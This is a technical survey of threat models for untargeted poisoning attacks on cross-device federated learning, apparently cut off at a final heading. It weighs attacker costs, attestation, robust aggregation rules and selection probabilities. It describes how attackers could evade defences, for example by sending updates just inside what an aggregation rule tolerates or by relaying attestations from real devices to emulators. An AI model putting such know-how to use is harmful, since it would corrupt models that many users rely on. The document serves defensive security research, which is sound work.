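# Threat models for untargeted attacks in cross-device federated learning

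## How cross-device federated learning works and what an untargeted attack does to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many devices or organisations without collecting that data in one place. A central server sends the current model to some of the participants, each of them trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results they send back. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016. Google has used it for next-word prediction in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). A participating device is called a client, and the model that the clients train together is called the global model.

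The training data stay on the clients, so the server cannot inspect the data and has to accept results from devices it does not control. An attacker who controls some of the clients can therefore damage the global model. The attack is untargeted if the attacker aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. The harm depends on how the server picks clients and combines their results, so a threat model has to start from the training procedure.

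### A training round

Training runs for T rounds, and in each round the server picks n of the N clients. A phone reports to the server only while it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which tens of thousands of phones may report within a given time window and the server randomly selects a few hundred. According to *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023), most research also assumes random selection, although other methods favour clients with fast hardware or especially useful data.

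The server sends the selected clients the global model and a training program. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the trained model minus the model it received. The server combines the updates into a single change to the global model using a formula called an aggregation rule, and the next round begins.

Bonawitz and colleagues observed that 6% to 10% of phones drop out of a round on average, because of errors, network failures or users picking up their phones. The server therefore invites 30% more phones than it needs, stops when enough updates have arrived and ignores the rest. If too few arrive in time, it abandons the round.

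The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k}$$

Here w_t is the global model in round t, Δ_k is the update from client k, and s_k is the amount of data that client trained on. A client with 200 examples counts four times as much as a client with 50. If all clients hold the same amount, the fraction is the plain average of the updates. In Bonawitz and colleagues' pseudocode, the client reports s_k along with its update, so a malicious client can exaggerate its weight unless the server caps it. Some systems also multiply the averaged update by a learning rate or pass it through a more elaborate optimiser before changing the model.

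An early Gboard model for next-word prediction had about 1.4 million parameters and needed 3,000 training rounds over five days, at two to three minutes a round, with data from 1.5 million users. Users saw no predictions from the intermediate models. An attack during training therefore reaches users only when the operator releases the finished model.

### Phones and organisations as clients

Federated learning is called cross-device when the clients are a very large number of phones or similar devices, and cross-silo when they are organisations, such as banks or hospitals. The table combines figures from Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and from Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*.

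| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Population N | Thousands to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| Clients per round n | Typically 50 to 5,000 | Usually all |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, varying over the day | Almost always |
| Drop-outs | 5% or more of a round | Few or none |
| Participation of one client | Often a single round, if any | Every round |

A malicious bank in a group of ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, while a single malicious phone among ten million will probably never take part. Results from one setting are therefore weak evidence about the other, but Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks had mostly simulated 50 to 100 clients and selected all of them in every round.

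The best-known production systems are cross-device, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with cross-silo practitioners. Google, Apple and Meta all run or have run such a system. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in these systems.

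Daly and colleagues (2026) give newer figures for Gboard. They trained a Japanese language model on Google's older system for 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, a round size somewhat above the range in the table. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during training, 8.5 million (23.9%) contributed, 20.5 million never received a training task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never completed any.

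Google has since put a successor into production in which phones no longer compute updates. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and programs on Google's servers do all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that keep the data confidential and let outsiders verify which code runs on it. A client therefore has no update to falsify, but it can still upload corrupted data. Anyone writing a threat model for a system "like Gboard" now has to specify which design they mean. The attacks in the literature that manipulate updates apply to the older design and to other systems in which devices compute their own updates.

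### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning is an attack on the training process. Researchers classify poisoning attacks first by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. In the terminology of Shejwalkar and colleagues, a targeted attack aims at a specific set or class of inputs, such as ten particular images. A backdoor attack aims at inputs with a chosen property, which may occur naturally, like stripes in the background of a picture of a car, or may be a mark that the attacker adds to the picture. An untargeted attack aims at all inputs and doesn't require anyone to alter them.

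Terminology varies between papers. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, but they note that a backdoor attack is in effect untargeted if the chosen property happens to be present in every test example. Much of the work on untargeted attacks also refers to Byzantine clients. "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes any participant that may send arbitrary values, whether through malice or a fault.

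The second distinction is how the attacker corrupts the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data on a client, and the client's unmodified software then trains on the changed data. The simplest method is to flip labels. In a task with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker can relabel every example of class y as class 9 − y, so that a 3 becomes a 6. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and doesn't need to do any training. Both require control of clients, which may be compromised (honest users' devices that the attacker has taken over) or fake (created and registered by the attacker).

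An attacker capable of model poisoning can send any update that data poisoning could produce, as well as updates that no training data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either argument is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50. Model poisoning requires deeper access, however, because it has to replace or bypass the client's software, which data poisoning leaves alone. An attacker can therefore expect to reach more clients with data poisoning.

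The choice may also affect drop-outs. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that drop-outs affect honest and malicious clients equally and so do not change the outcome. That is reasonable for data poisoning, where the malicious client does the same work as the others. But a client that skips training can respond sooner, which is an advantage if the server closes the round once enough updates have arrived. In one Gboard-era population that Bonawitz and colleagues logged, the server rejected 22% of training sessions because the result came too late.

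### Aggregation rules

Under plain averaging, a single client can move the result arbitrarily far by sending a large enough update. Rules designed to prevent this are called robust aggregation rules, and the same few appear in nearly all published tests.

With norm bounding, the server still averages the updates but first limits the length of each one. It sets a threshold τ and computes each update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the norm exceeds τ, the server multiplies the update by τ divided by the norm, which reduces its length to τ without changing its direction.

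The median and the trimmed mean work on each model parameter separately. With the median, the server takes the middle of the n submitted values (or the midpoint between the two middle ones if n is even). With the trimmed mean, it discards the m largest and the m smallest values and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious clients in the round.

Multi-Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. It builds on an earlier rule, Krum, which adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum repeats this choice among the remaining updates until it has selected c updates, subject to n − c > 2m + 2, and then averages them. Bulyan selects updates with Multi-Krum and then takes a trimmed mean of the selection.

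Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum need m, the number of malicious clients selected, as an input. A real server has to guess this number, so an experiment that supplies the true value makes the defence look better than it would in practice. Every rule except the average also needs access to individual updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, normally prevents this.

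A model with a single parameter can show how the rules differ. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine are honest and send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4, so the average and median of their values are both 1.0. The tenth is malicious and sends −100.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (9.0 − 100) / 10 | −9.1 | 10.1 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 1.5 | (9.0 − 1.5) / 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
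| Median | midpoint of 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | −100 and 1.4 discarded, 7.6 / 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Averaging moves the parameter about nine times as far as it should go, in the wrong direction. Norm bounding shrinks −100 to −1.5, which still lowers the result by a quarter, but sending −1,000 instead would not lower it further. The median is the same whether the malicious value is −100 or 0.5, and it cannot leave the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Multi-Krum with m = 1 may keep at most five of the ten updates here, and it excludes −100 because that value is too far from the others.

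Shejwalkar and colleagues formulate the attacker's problem as finding the malicious update that maximises the distance between the aggregate under attack and the average of the benign updates, which is the distance in the last column of the table. Against a robust rule, the best choice is usually an update that stays just inside whatever the rule tolerates, so a competent attacker would not send −100 to a server that uses one. This leaves little room in a model with one parameter, but many small deviations can add up in a model with a million.

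Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that applications used only the average in practice, because it takes little computation. By 2024, however, Google had trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model reveals very little about any one user. The method adds noise to the aggregate and clips each update to a maximum norm, which amounts to norm bounding. The clipping restrains an attacker only if it happens outside the attacker's control. Daly and colleagues described clipping in 2024 as a local operation, which means it runs on the device, and a client that writes its own update can skip it.

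### Measuring the damage

The distance between two aggregates measures an attack's effect in one round. The usual measure for the whole attack is accuracy loss, which is the final global model's test accuracy without the attack minus its test accuracy with the attack, in percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model for recognising handwritten characters that reaches 85% without an attack and between 78% and 82% with one. The accuracy loss is 3 to 7 points, or 3.5% to 8.2% as a relative loss. Papers do not always make clear which they report. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), for example, summarises its results as an attack that often cuts accuracy by more than a factor of 2, which could mean a fall from 90% to below 45% or from 60% to below 30%.

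The comparison also has to use the same aggregation rule on both sides, since robust rules can reduce accuracy even without an attack. In a test without an attack, with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for the average, norm bounding and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Bulyan 81.1%. Comparing Bulyan under attack with the average without an attack would therefore count the 5.5 points lost by using Bulyan as damage from the attack.

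A researcher can measure the damage from an attack by training the model with and without it, but an operator has only one model. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a loss of a few points of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time because the application has no reliable benchmark, so the operator takes 78% or 82% for the best achievable accuracy and never learns that 85% was possible. They suggest that a company might use such an attack against a competitor's product.

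However, operators test a model before they release it. After training, they evaluate it on held-out clients, then run an A/B test in which some users get the new model and others keep the previous one, and finally release it in stages. Bonawitz and colleagues expect the A/B test to catch an inferior model, whatever the cause.

Whether the operator would catch an attack depends on which model it uses for comparison. The next-word model described above got its first suggestion right in 16.4% of cases, compared with 13.0% for the older model. If an attack had lowered that accuracy by two percentage points, to 14.4%, the model would still have beaten the older one. But Google also had a similar network trained on a server with other data, and the federated model matched it, so a two-point loss would have stood out in that comparison. The argument about unnoticed losses is therefore strongest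 for a new application with no such reference, or where the attack only removes part of an improvement. A model that an attack pushes below its predecessor is likely to fail the A/B test, unless the predecessor was trained under the same attack.

For a recent English Gboard model, Daly and colleagues ran an A/B experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group and looked at metrics such as typing speed and how often users changed a suggestion. Lower prediction accuracy affects these metrics only to the extent that it changes how people type.

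### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal of an untargeted attack is to lower accuracy on all inputs, and most papers also require the malicious updates to get past the aggregation rule. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the global model, honest clients' data and updates, and the server's aggregation rule. Capability covers the share f of all N clients that the attacker controls, whether it can write updates or only corrupt data, and whether it can act once or throughout training. Avent and colleagues also ask whether malicious clients can coordinate within a round or across rounds.

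A threat model can strictly limit what an attacker knows while allowing it to control many clients. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker that has no training data, sees no benign updates and does not know the server's defence. It has only the global model that the server sends to clients, which also reveals the number of classes. However, it can add fake clients until it controls up to half of the population, or f = 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider f = 0.01% a realistic upper limit for model poisoning. With the 35.5 million phones available for the Japanese Gboard model, an attacker would need to add about 3,550 fake clients to reach 0.01% and 35.5 million to reach 50%.

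## Deciding how the attacker gets its clients

Any value of f in a threat model implies that the attacker has a way to get that many clients. The attacker can corrupt the data on real devices without changing their software, take over real devices completely, register fake clients, or combine a few compromised clients with many fake ones. The percentages in the table are upper limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for large production systems.

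| Route | Control over the update | Main cost | Main obstacle | Plausible f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data on real devices | Indirect, because unmodified software computes it | Phones, or access to the data on them | Limited effect per client | Up to about 0.1% |
| Compromised clients | Full | Breaking into devices and staying hidden | Anti-malware services, frequent changes to the app | Up to about 0.01% |
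| Fake clients | Full, if the server accepts modified software | Computing power or cheap hardware | Attestation | Disputed |
| A few compromised clients and many fake ones | As for fake clients, with some real data | A few break-ins plus the fake clients | Attestation of the fake clients | As for fake clients |

### Whether the attacker has to know who takes part

Huang and colleagues chose fake clients because an attacker who wants to corrupt an honest client has to know which device it is, and cross-device learning does not tell participants about each other. Only internet service providers and a few similar outsiders can identify participants by watching network traffic, and even they learn little if participants use an anonymity network.

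The argument fits one of their own examples, a study of people who live with a rare disease. The organisers may have no access to medical records that would identify patients, so they invite the public to take part. Patients may join through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, because an insurer or employer could use the diagnosis against them. An attacker would have to find a few phones among billions to compromise these participants, but could register its own client without any search.

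The argument is much weaker for an application with many users. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical campaign against a system such as Gboard, in which malware infects Android phones indiscriminately. Each infected phone checks locally whether it takes part in federated learning, so the attacker doesn't need a list of participants.

Anonymity still makes such a campaign more expensive, because many of the infected devices are useless to the attacker. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) considers an attacker who buys access to hacked traffic cameras or routers from the owner of a botnet, a network of hacked devices under remote control. Botnet owners generally don't know which applications run on their devices. If one device in 100 has the target application, the attacker has to buy access to 100 devices for each compromised client.

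By the same reasoning, for any application, the number of devices an attacker must infect at random to compromise one client is roughly one divided by the share of devices that take part. This number is small for a keyboard with a billion installations, but it is two million for a study with 500 participants among a billion phones, which makes indiscriminate infection hopeless. A threat model can therefore use the identity argument to rule out compromised clients in a small or secret population, but not in a popular application.

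### The cost of taking over phones

Papers on attacks have assumed that the attacker compromises up to 25% of clients, and papers on defences have assumed up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The attacker could buy phones and root them (gain full administrative control), but at about $25 each, 250 million phones would cost about $6.25 billion. The attacker could also pay for access to an existing botnet or build a new one by compromising a popular app.

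Running the botnet adds to the expense. The attacker has to evade anti-malware software and the platform's abuse detection. It may also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app and to work out what the training tasks do, since these change often.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also doubt that anyone with such access would use it for poisoning. The same attacker could steal login details, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. It could also change how the app behaves on the phones it controls, which would imitate the effects of a poisoned model without attacking training. They think an insider at the app's developer could more plausibly control a double-digit percentage of clients, but such an insider could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

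These arguments are convincing against a share of 25%, but much weaker when the share is small. At the same price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, which a large company or a government could afford. A small share also makes direct tampering less effective compared with poisoning. An attacker who controls a quarter of all phones can already spoil the app for a quarter of its users. With 0.01% of phones, tampering reaches one user in 10,000, while a poisoned model reaches everyone who receives it. A competitor who wants the product to fail would also gain little from stealing bank details.

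For realistic tests, Shejwalkar and colleagues propose ceilings on the share of clients an attacker controls, on the order of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The first is higher because data poisoning needs less access to the device. The figures are informed judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions among experts in federated learning, not measurements of how many clients attackers control. Two of the four researchers worked at Google Research, which gave them good access to people who run a federated learning system, but their employer also had an interest in finding it safe.

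They are also percentages, whereas an attacker pays per device. The next table converts them into numbers of phones at $25 each, excluding the cost of engineers and of staying hidden.

| Population N | 0.01% of clients | Price | 0.1% of clients | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $25 | 10 | $250 |
| 1 million | 100 | $2,500 | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 35.5 million | 3,550 | $88,750 | 35,500 | $887,500 |
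| 1 billion | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 1 million | $25 million |

Controlling 0.01% of clients is hard for an attacker on Gboard, but in a population of one million it takes only 100 phones, or $2,500 at $25 each. A paper that applies the ceilings to a small application so needs a separate reason for them, such as a check that makes each additional phone much more expensive.

### Poisoning data on unmodified phones

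An attacker who limits itself to data poisoning can avoid most of these costs. A keyboard model trains on what people type, so an attacker can poison its data by typing prepared text. Bonawitz and colleagues say that Google's design does not address the concern that farms of uncompromised phones could steer a model through their content. These phones run genuine software on genuine hardware, so checking either would not reveal the attack. They can also stay idle and plugged in all day, so the server may select them more often than ordinary phones.

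An attacker that uses data poisoning gives up direct control of the update, but it may be able to give the update more weight. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a malicious client up to 100 times the average amount of training data. They set a limit because a phone cannot process an unlimited amount in one round. Under federated averaging, if 0.1% of clients each held 100 times the average, they would receive about 9% of the total weight over the training, unless the server caps the amount. A threat model for data poisoning should therefore state the amount of data per malicious client as well as f.

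### Malware without a central controller

Mouri and colleagues accept that a successful attack needs about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a population of one million. They argue that nobody could reliably coordinate that many, because phones join and leave unpredictably, firewalls may detect the traffic, and the attack fails if defenders shut down the server that controls the phones. They also doubt that fake clients are a good substitute, since checks on clients may expose them. Instead, they propose malware that acts independently on each phone and uses only the data and global models found there.

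They consider this a more realistic way to reach a large share than fake clients, and cite three cases of real malware. Triada and Joker infected Android devices, and Stuxnet selectively attacked industrial control systems. These cases show that malware can spread unnoticed and choose its targets, but not that it has ever reached a fifth of an application's users, as the scenario requires.

An attacker whose malware runs independently on each device doesn't have to coordinate the devices, but still has to infect 200,000 of them. Mouri and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues against coordinated attacks, but much of that argument is about what it takes to break into phones and stay undetected, which applies equally to independent malware. Mouri and colleagues also assume that an infected phone communicates with nothing outside itself except the training server, so it can't receive new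 code when the app or the training task changes. The attacker has to finish before that happens or infect the phones again. Their scenario is a good reason to study malicious clients that share no information, but a threat model still has to justify a large f separately.

### Fake clients and attestation

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that compromising a large share of a production system's clients is too expensive. They reject Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that this makes such systems safe, because an attacker can add fake clients instead. Free emulators can run several simulated Android phones at once on an ordinary computer. The attacker fully controls each emulated phone and doesn't have to avoid alerting an owner or get past the security software on someone else's device.

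Cao and Gong also object that a security claim has to cover the worst case. A single compromised client could do substantial damage if the server selected it near the end of training, however unlikely that selection is.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already block mass registration. If an attacker could operate millions of fake accounts, they argue, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether the server would accept an emulator than about the price of one, and whether the server would accept it depends on what attestation can check.

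#### What attestation checks

Google's 2019 system used Android's remote attestation for this purpose. Shejwalkar and colleagues referred to SafetyNet, which Google has since replaced with the Play Integrity API. According to Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, the newer service can report to an app's server whether the app is unmodified and came from Google Play, and whether it runs on a certified Android device. Developers can also request warnings about known malware, unusually frequent requests and devices they have flagged before.

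According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, the checks on the device have relied on a key in its hardware since May 2025, on phones with Android 13 or later. A device can meet three standards:

- **Basic integrity** requires a physical Android device, but its owner may have rooted it or installed another operating system.
- **Device integrity** also requires a certified operating system from the manufacturer and a locked bootloader, the program that starts the operating system.
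- **Strong integrity** adds the condition that the device received security updates within the last year.

An emulator on a computer should fail all three. A phone rooted by unlocking its bootloader can meet only the first. A server that requires device integrity therefore excludes Cao and Gong's fake clients and many of the rooted $25 phones in Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate. An unmodified phone bought by the attacker still passes, but it runs the genuine app and can only poison data. Strict attestation thus pushes an attacker with its own hardware from model poisoning towards data poisoning, where each client does less harm.

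Apple offers a similar service called App Attest. Apple told developers in 2026 that it helps a server confirm that the app runs on genuine Apple hardware and protects against modified copies of the app.

#### Where attestation falls short

An attacker can use a real device to obtain attestations for software that runs elsewhere. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* warns that abusers commonly obtain valid results from real devices and pass them to bots on rooted phones and emulators. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explained that a device set up for the purpose can obtain attestations from a legitimate copy of the app and relay them to illegitimate copies on other devices. The engineer confirmed that another device cannot sign requests with a key attested on the first, so the first would presumably have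 to stay involved for as long as the fake clients were active.

Both companies count attestations per device. Google tells the app's server how many attestations the app generated on a device in the past hour. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes an approximate count of the keys attested on one device over 30 days. Neither count stops an attacker who keeps each device's total inconspicuous, but it limits how many fake clients one phone can support. If a $25 phone could support five before the operator noticed, each fake client would cost at least $5 in hardware. Twenty thousand emulated clients would then require 4,000 real phones, rather than just a few computers running emulators.

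Google advises developers not to use the Play Integrity API as their only defence against abuse, and Apple acknowledges in *Assessing fraud risk* that nobody can detect fraud with absolute certainty. Google reports that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is Google's own comparison, and apps that adopt the features may differ from the others in other ways. Even if the features caused the whole reduction, these apps would still have a fifth as much unauthorised use as the others, while some threat models assume no fake clients at all.

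Attestation is also optional. The Play Integrity API leaves the developer to decide what to do with a bad result. By default, an app may make 10,000 requests a day, though developers on Google Play can ask for more. Training the Japanese Gboard model used an average of about 513,000 contributions a day. Another developer who trained at that rate and checked every contribution would need about fifty times the default quota.

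Stricter checks can also exclude honest users. When Google made recent security updates a condition of strong integrity, it estimated that the number of devices meeting the standard would fall by about 14.5%. On phones running Android 12 or earlier, the device check may still fall back on software, which gives weaker evidence. An operator that wants training data from old phones has to accept weaker evidence from some of them.

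Finally, the documented standards cover the device and the app, not the truth of the training data. They also barely cover malware that takes control of a running phone without changing its bootloader or operating-system image. Google's malware warning may catch a known program, but Mouri and colleagues assume unknown vulnerabilities. It is an open question whether their malware would pass attestation, and their case for malware over fake clients depends heavily on the answer.

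### How anonymity limits the server

Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it used attestation instead of checking users' identities. This protects users, but without accounts, the server cannot easily limit each person to one client or recognise an excluded client that registers again. In the rare-disease study, anonymity prevents an attacker from finding honest patients, but it would also make it easier for the attacker to pose as many patients. Tor would hide network addresses, so the server could not limit registrations by address either.

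The server also has trouble keeping a record of each client's behaviour. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server holds individual updates only in memory until it has combined them, so that there are no stored logs for someone inside the data centre to attack. With secure aggregation, the server cannot inspect individual updates even before combining them. A defence that trusts clients according to their past updates would lack the records it needs in such a system.

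Some defences look for fake clients without knowing who they are. FoolsGold, for example, looks for updates that are too similar, on the assumption that one attacker controls the clients that sent them. Huang and colleagues consider it easy for an attacker to evade by adding a little random noise to each malicious update. FoolsGold is also incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

Phone platforms let developers store a small amount of data about a device without revealing the user's identity. Google's device recall, still in beta, stores three yes-or-no values that survive a reset or a reinstallation of the app. Apple's DeviceCheck stores two, according to *Limitations of Apple DeviceCheck and Apple App Attest*, a page by Approov, which sells a competing product. An operator could use one value to mark devices that have already contributed to a model, which would prevent a phone from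 returning as a new client but would not limit how many phones an attacker can buy. To mark a device as malicious, the operator would need evidence against that device, which secure aggregation hides.

### A few compromised clients and many fake ones

Fake clients have no honest user's data, which makes it harder for the attacker to write updates that resemble benign ones. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attacker that compromises a few real clients, trains a diffusion model (a type of image generator) on their data, and gives the synthetic images to its fake clients. In each round, the attacker uses some of these images to estimate what benign updates look like, then chooses a malicious update that deviates from them as far as the aggregation rule allows. If suitable public data exist, the attacker does not need to compromise any real clients.

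They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients. The server selected 25 of these clients in each of 2,000 rounds. They assumed that a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target application. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when the attacker controls about 10% of the enlarged population. Norm bounding used a threshold of 0.5.

| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
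|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 40 | 1 | 26 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 54 | 35 | 29 |
| 3 compromised, 108 fake | $300 | 55 | 47 | 33 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 56 | 48 | 34 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 56 | 49 | 37 |

The difference is largest against Multi-Krum, which prevented most of the damage from fake clients without data. Adding one compromised client raised the loss from 1 point to 35, even though that client had no images for three of the ten classes and only one image of an aeroplane. With three compromised clients, the hybrid attack did nearly as much damage as 100 compromised clients. At f = 5%, the loss was 0.7 points with fake clients alone, 13 with one compromised client among them, and 21 with three. A group of 50 compromised clients also caused a loss of 21 points.

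This improvement may not come entirely from the data, because the attack method also changed. The purely fake clients used Cao and Gong's attack, which works without knowledge of the aggregation rule, while the hybrid and compromised clients used a stronger attack adapted to the rule. The results do not separate the two effects. Mozaffari and colleagues also measured the model's highest accuracy in any round rather than its accuracy at the end, so their figures would understate the final loss of accuracy if an attack damaged the model late in training.

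The hybrid attack's cost advantage depends on the assumption that only one hacked device in 100 has the application. If all of them had it, 100 compromised clients would cost $100, and the hybrid attack would save nothing. The attack is therefore most attractive against applications that run on a small share of the devices for sale.

The hybrid attacker still needs many clients. To control 5% of a population that started with 35.5 million phones, it would have to add about 1.9 million clients, nearly all of them fake. A few compromised phones would supply the data, but each fake client would still have to pass attestation. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers cannot insert fake clients on a large scale into applications such as Gboard and Siri, and expect a small share of compromised clients there instead. They consider the hybrid attacker plausible for networked cameras and routers,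 and purely fake clients plausible on insecure platforms or in a model trained on data from the users of a social network with many fake accounts.

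## Calculating how often malicious clients are selected

A malicious client can send an update only in rounds for which the server selects it. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on the share of clients it controls (f), the number of clients the server selects per round (n), the number of rounds (T) and how the server selects clients.

### The formulas for random selection

Suppose the server picks n of the N clients at random in each round, and the attacker controls fN of them. As *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the number of malicious clients in the round, m, then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

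$$P(m = k) = \frac{\binom{fN}{k}\binom{N-fN}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the selections with exactly k malicious clients, and the denominator counts all possible selections. In the paper's example, 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 20, so the chance of selecting at least one malicious client in any single round is about 68%. The chance of this happening in ten consecutive rounds is about 2%.

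If N is much larger than n, drawing one client hardly changes the odds for the next, and the simpler binomial distribution is accurate enough:

$$P(m = k) \approx \binom{n}{k} f^k (1-f)^{n-k}$$

The binomial formula does not contain N, so a given f leads to the same result in a population of a million as in one of a billion. The expected number of malicious clients in a round is fn under both distributions. The other quantities a threat model needs follow from the binomial formula, where b is the number of malicious clients an aggregation rule tolerates.

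| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| No malicious client in a round | $(1-f)^n$ |
| At least one malicious client in T rounds | $1-(1-f)^{nT}$ |
| More than b malicious clients in a round | $q = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{n}{k}f^k(1-f)^{n-k}$ |
| More than b in at least one of T rounds | $1-(1-q)^T$ |

Except where credited to a paper, the probabilities below are arithmetic from these formulas, not published results.

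### Very few malicious clients in a large population

If f = 0.01%, the proposed ceiling for model poisoning, and n = 50, the probability that a round has no malicious client is 0.9999^50, or 99.5%. About 0.5% of rounds, or 5 in 1,000, therefore include at least one. But the probability that the server selects at least one malicious client over 1,000 rounds is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or 99.3%. A paper that gives only one of these figures can make the same attack look either negligible or almost certain.

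Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of cross-device learning to the many rounds without any compromised client. In Cao and Gong's worst case, a compromised client is selected near the end of training. With these numbers, the chance of this happening at least once is 4.9% in the last 10 rounds and 39% in the last 100. The attacker therefore has little chance of damaging the final model if it recovers within 10 rounds, but a good chance if recovery takes 100. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) reports that a model may not regain its accuracy after a severe attack, even after several rounds without one.

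The result also depends heavily on the choice of n = 50, which is at the low end for production systems. With the same f and the 6,500 phones per round of the Japanese Gboard model, 48% of rounds would contain a malicious client, and the attacker would send about 1,950 updates over the 3,000 rounds. Assuming equal amounts of data, each update would count for 1/6,500 of the average instead of 1/50, so larger rounds let the attacker contribute more often but with less influence each time.

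That dilution does not protect plain averaging if the size of updates is unlimited, because the attacker can send a larger update. Consistent with this, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that n made no noticeable difference in their tests, except that a larger n strengthened model poisoning against plain averaging.

#### When the share is less than one client

The same formulas show a problem with simulating such small shares. The table applies f = 0.01% to the three datasets that Shejwalkar and colleagues used: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records).

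| Dataset | N | n | T | Malicious clients | Expected malicious updates | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 29% |

In the CIFAR-10 setting, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so that percentage cannot represent a fixed group of compromised devices. A single compromised client would make up 0.1% of the population, and the server would select it about 25 times. A simulation can reach 0.01% only in another way, for example by deciding separately in each round whether a selected client is malicious. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* describes similar behaviour in its simulation software, Flower, where a client may act honestly in one round and maliciously in another.

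With so few malicious updates, the outcome of a single run also depends heavily on chance. In the Purchase setting, more than a quarter of runs would include no attack. Experiments at this scale need many runs, and researchers should report how many malicious updates the server received in each.

### Many malicious clients in a small population

Laboratory experiments often use a much smaller population with a much larger malicious share. Suppose N = 100, n = 10 and f = 20%, so 20 clients are malicious. N is too small for the binomial formula, which would give 10.7% as the share of rounds without an attacker. The exact distribution follows.

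| Malicious clients in the round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 9.5% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 20.9% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Krum requires n to be at least 2m + 3, so with ten clients it tolerates at most three malicious ones. The average round has only two, but about 11% of rounds have four or more. The chance of exceeding Krum's limit at least once is therefore 69% after 10 rounds and 99.7% after 50. Multi-Krum does not help, because with m = 3 its condition allows it to keep only one of the ten updates, which makes it equivalent to Krum.

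Some experiments avoid the problem by giving the defence the true number of malicious clients, m, in each round, as Cao and Gong do for the trimmed mean. In this setting, a server that always assumed the average of two malicious clients would trim too little in about 32% of rounds.

#### One bad round in a long training run

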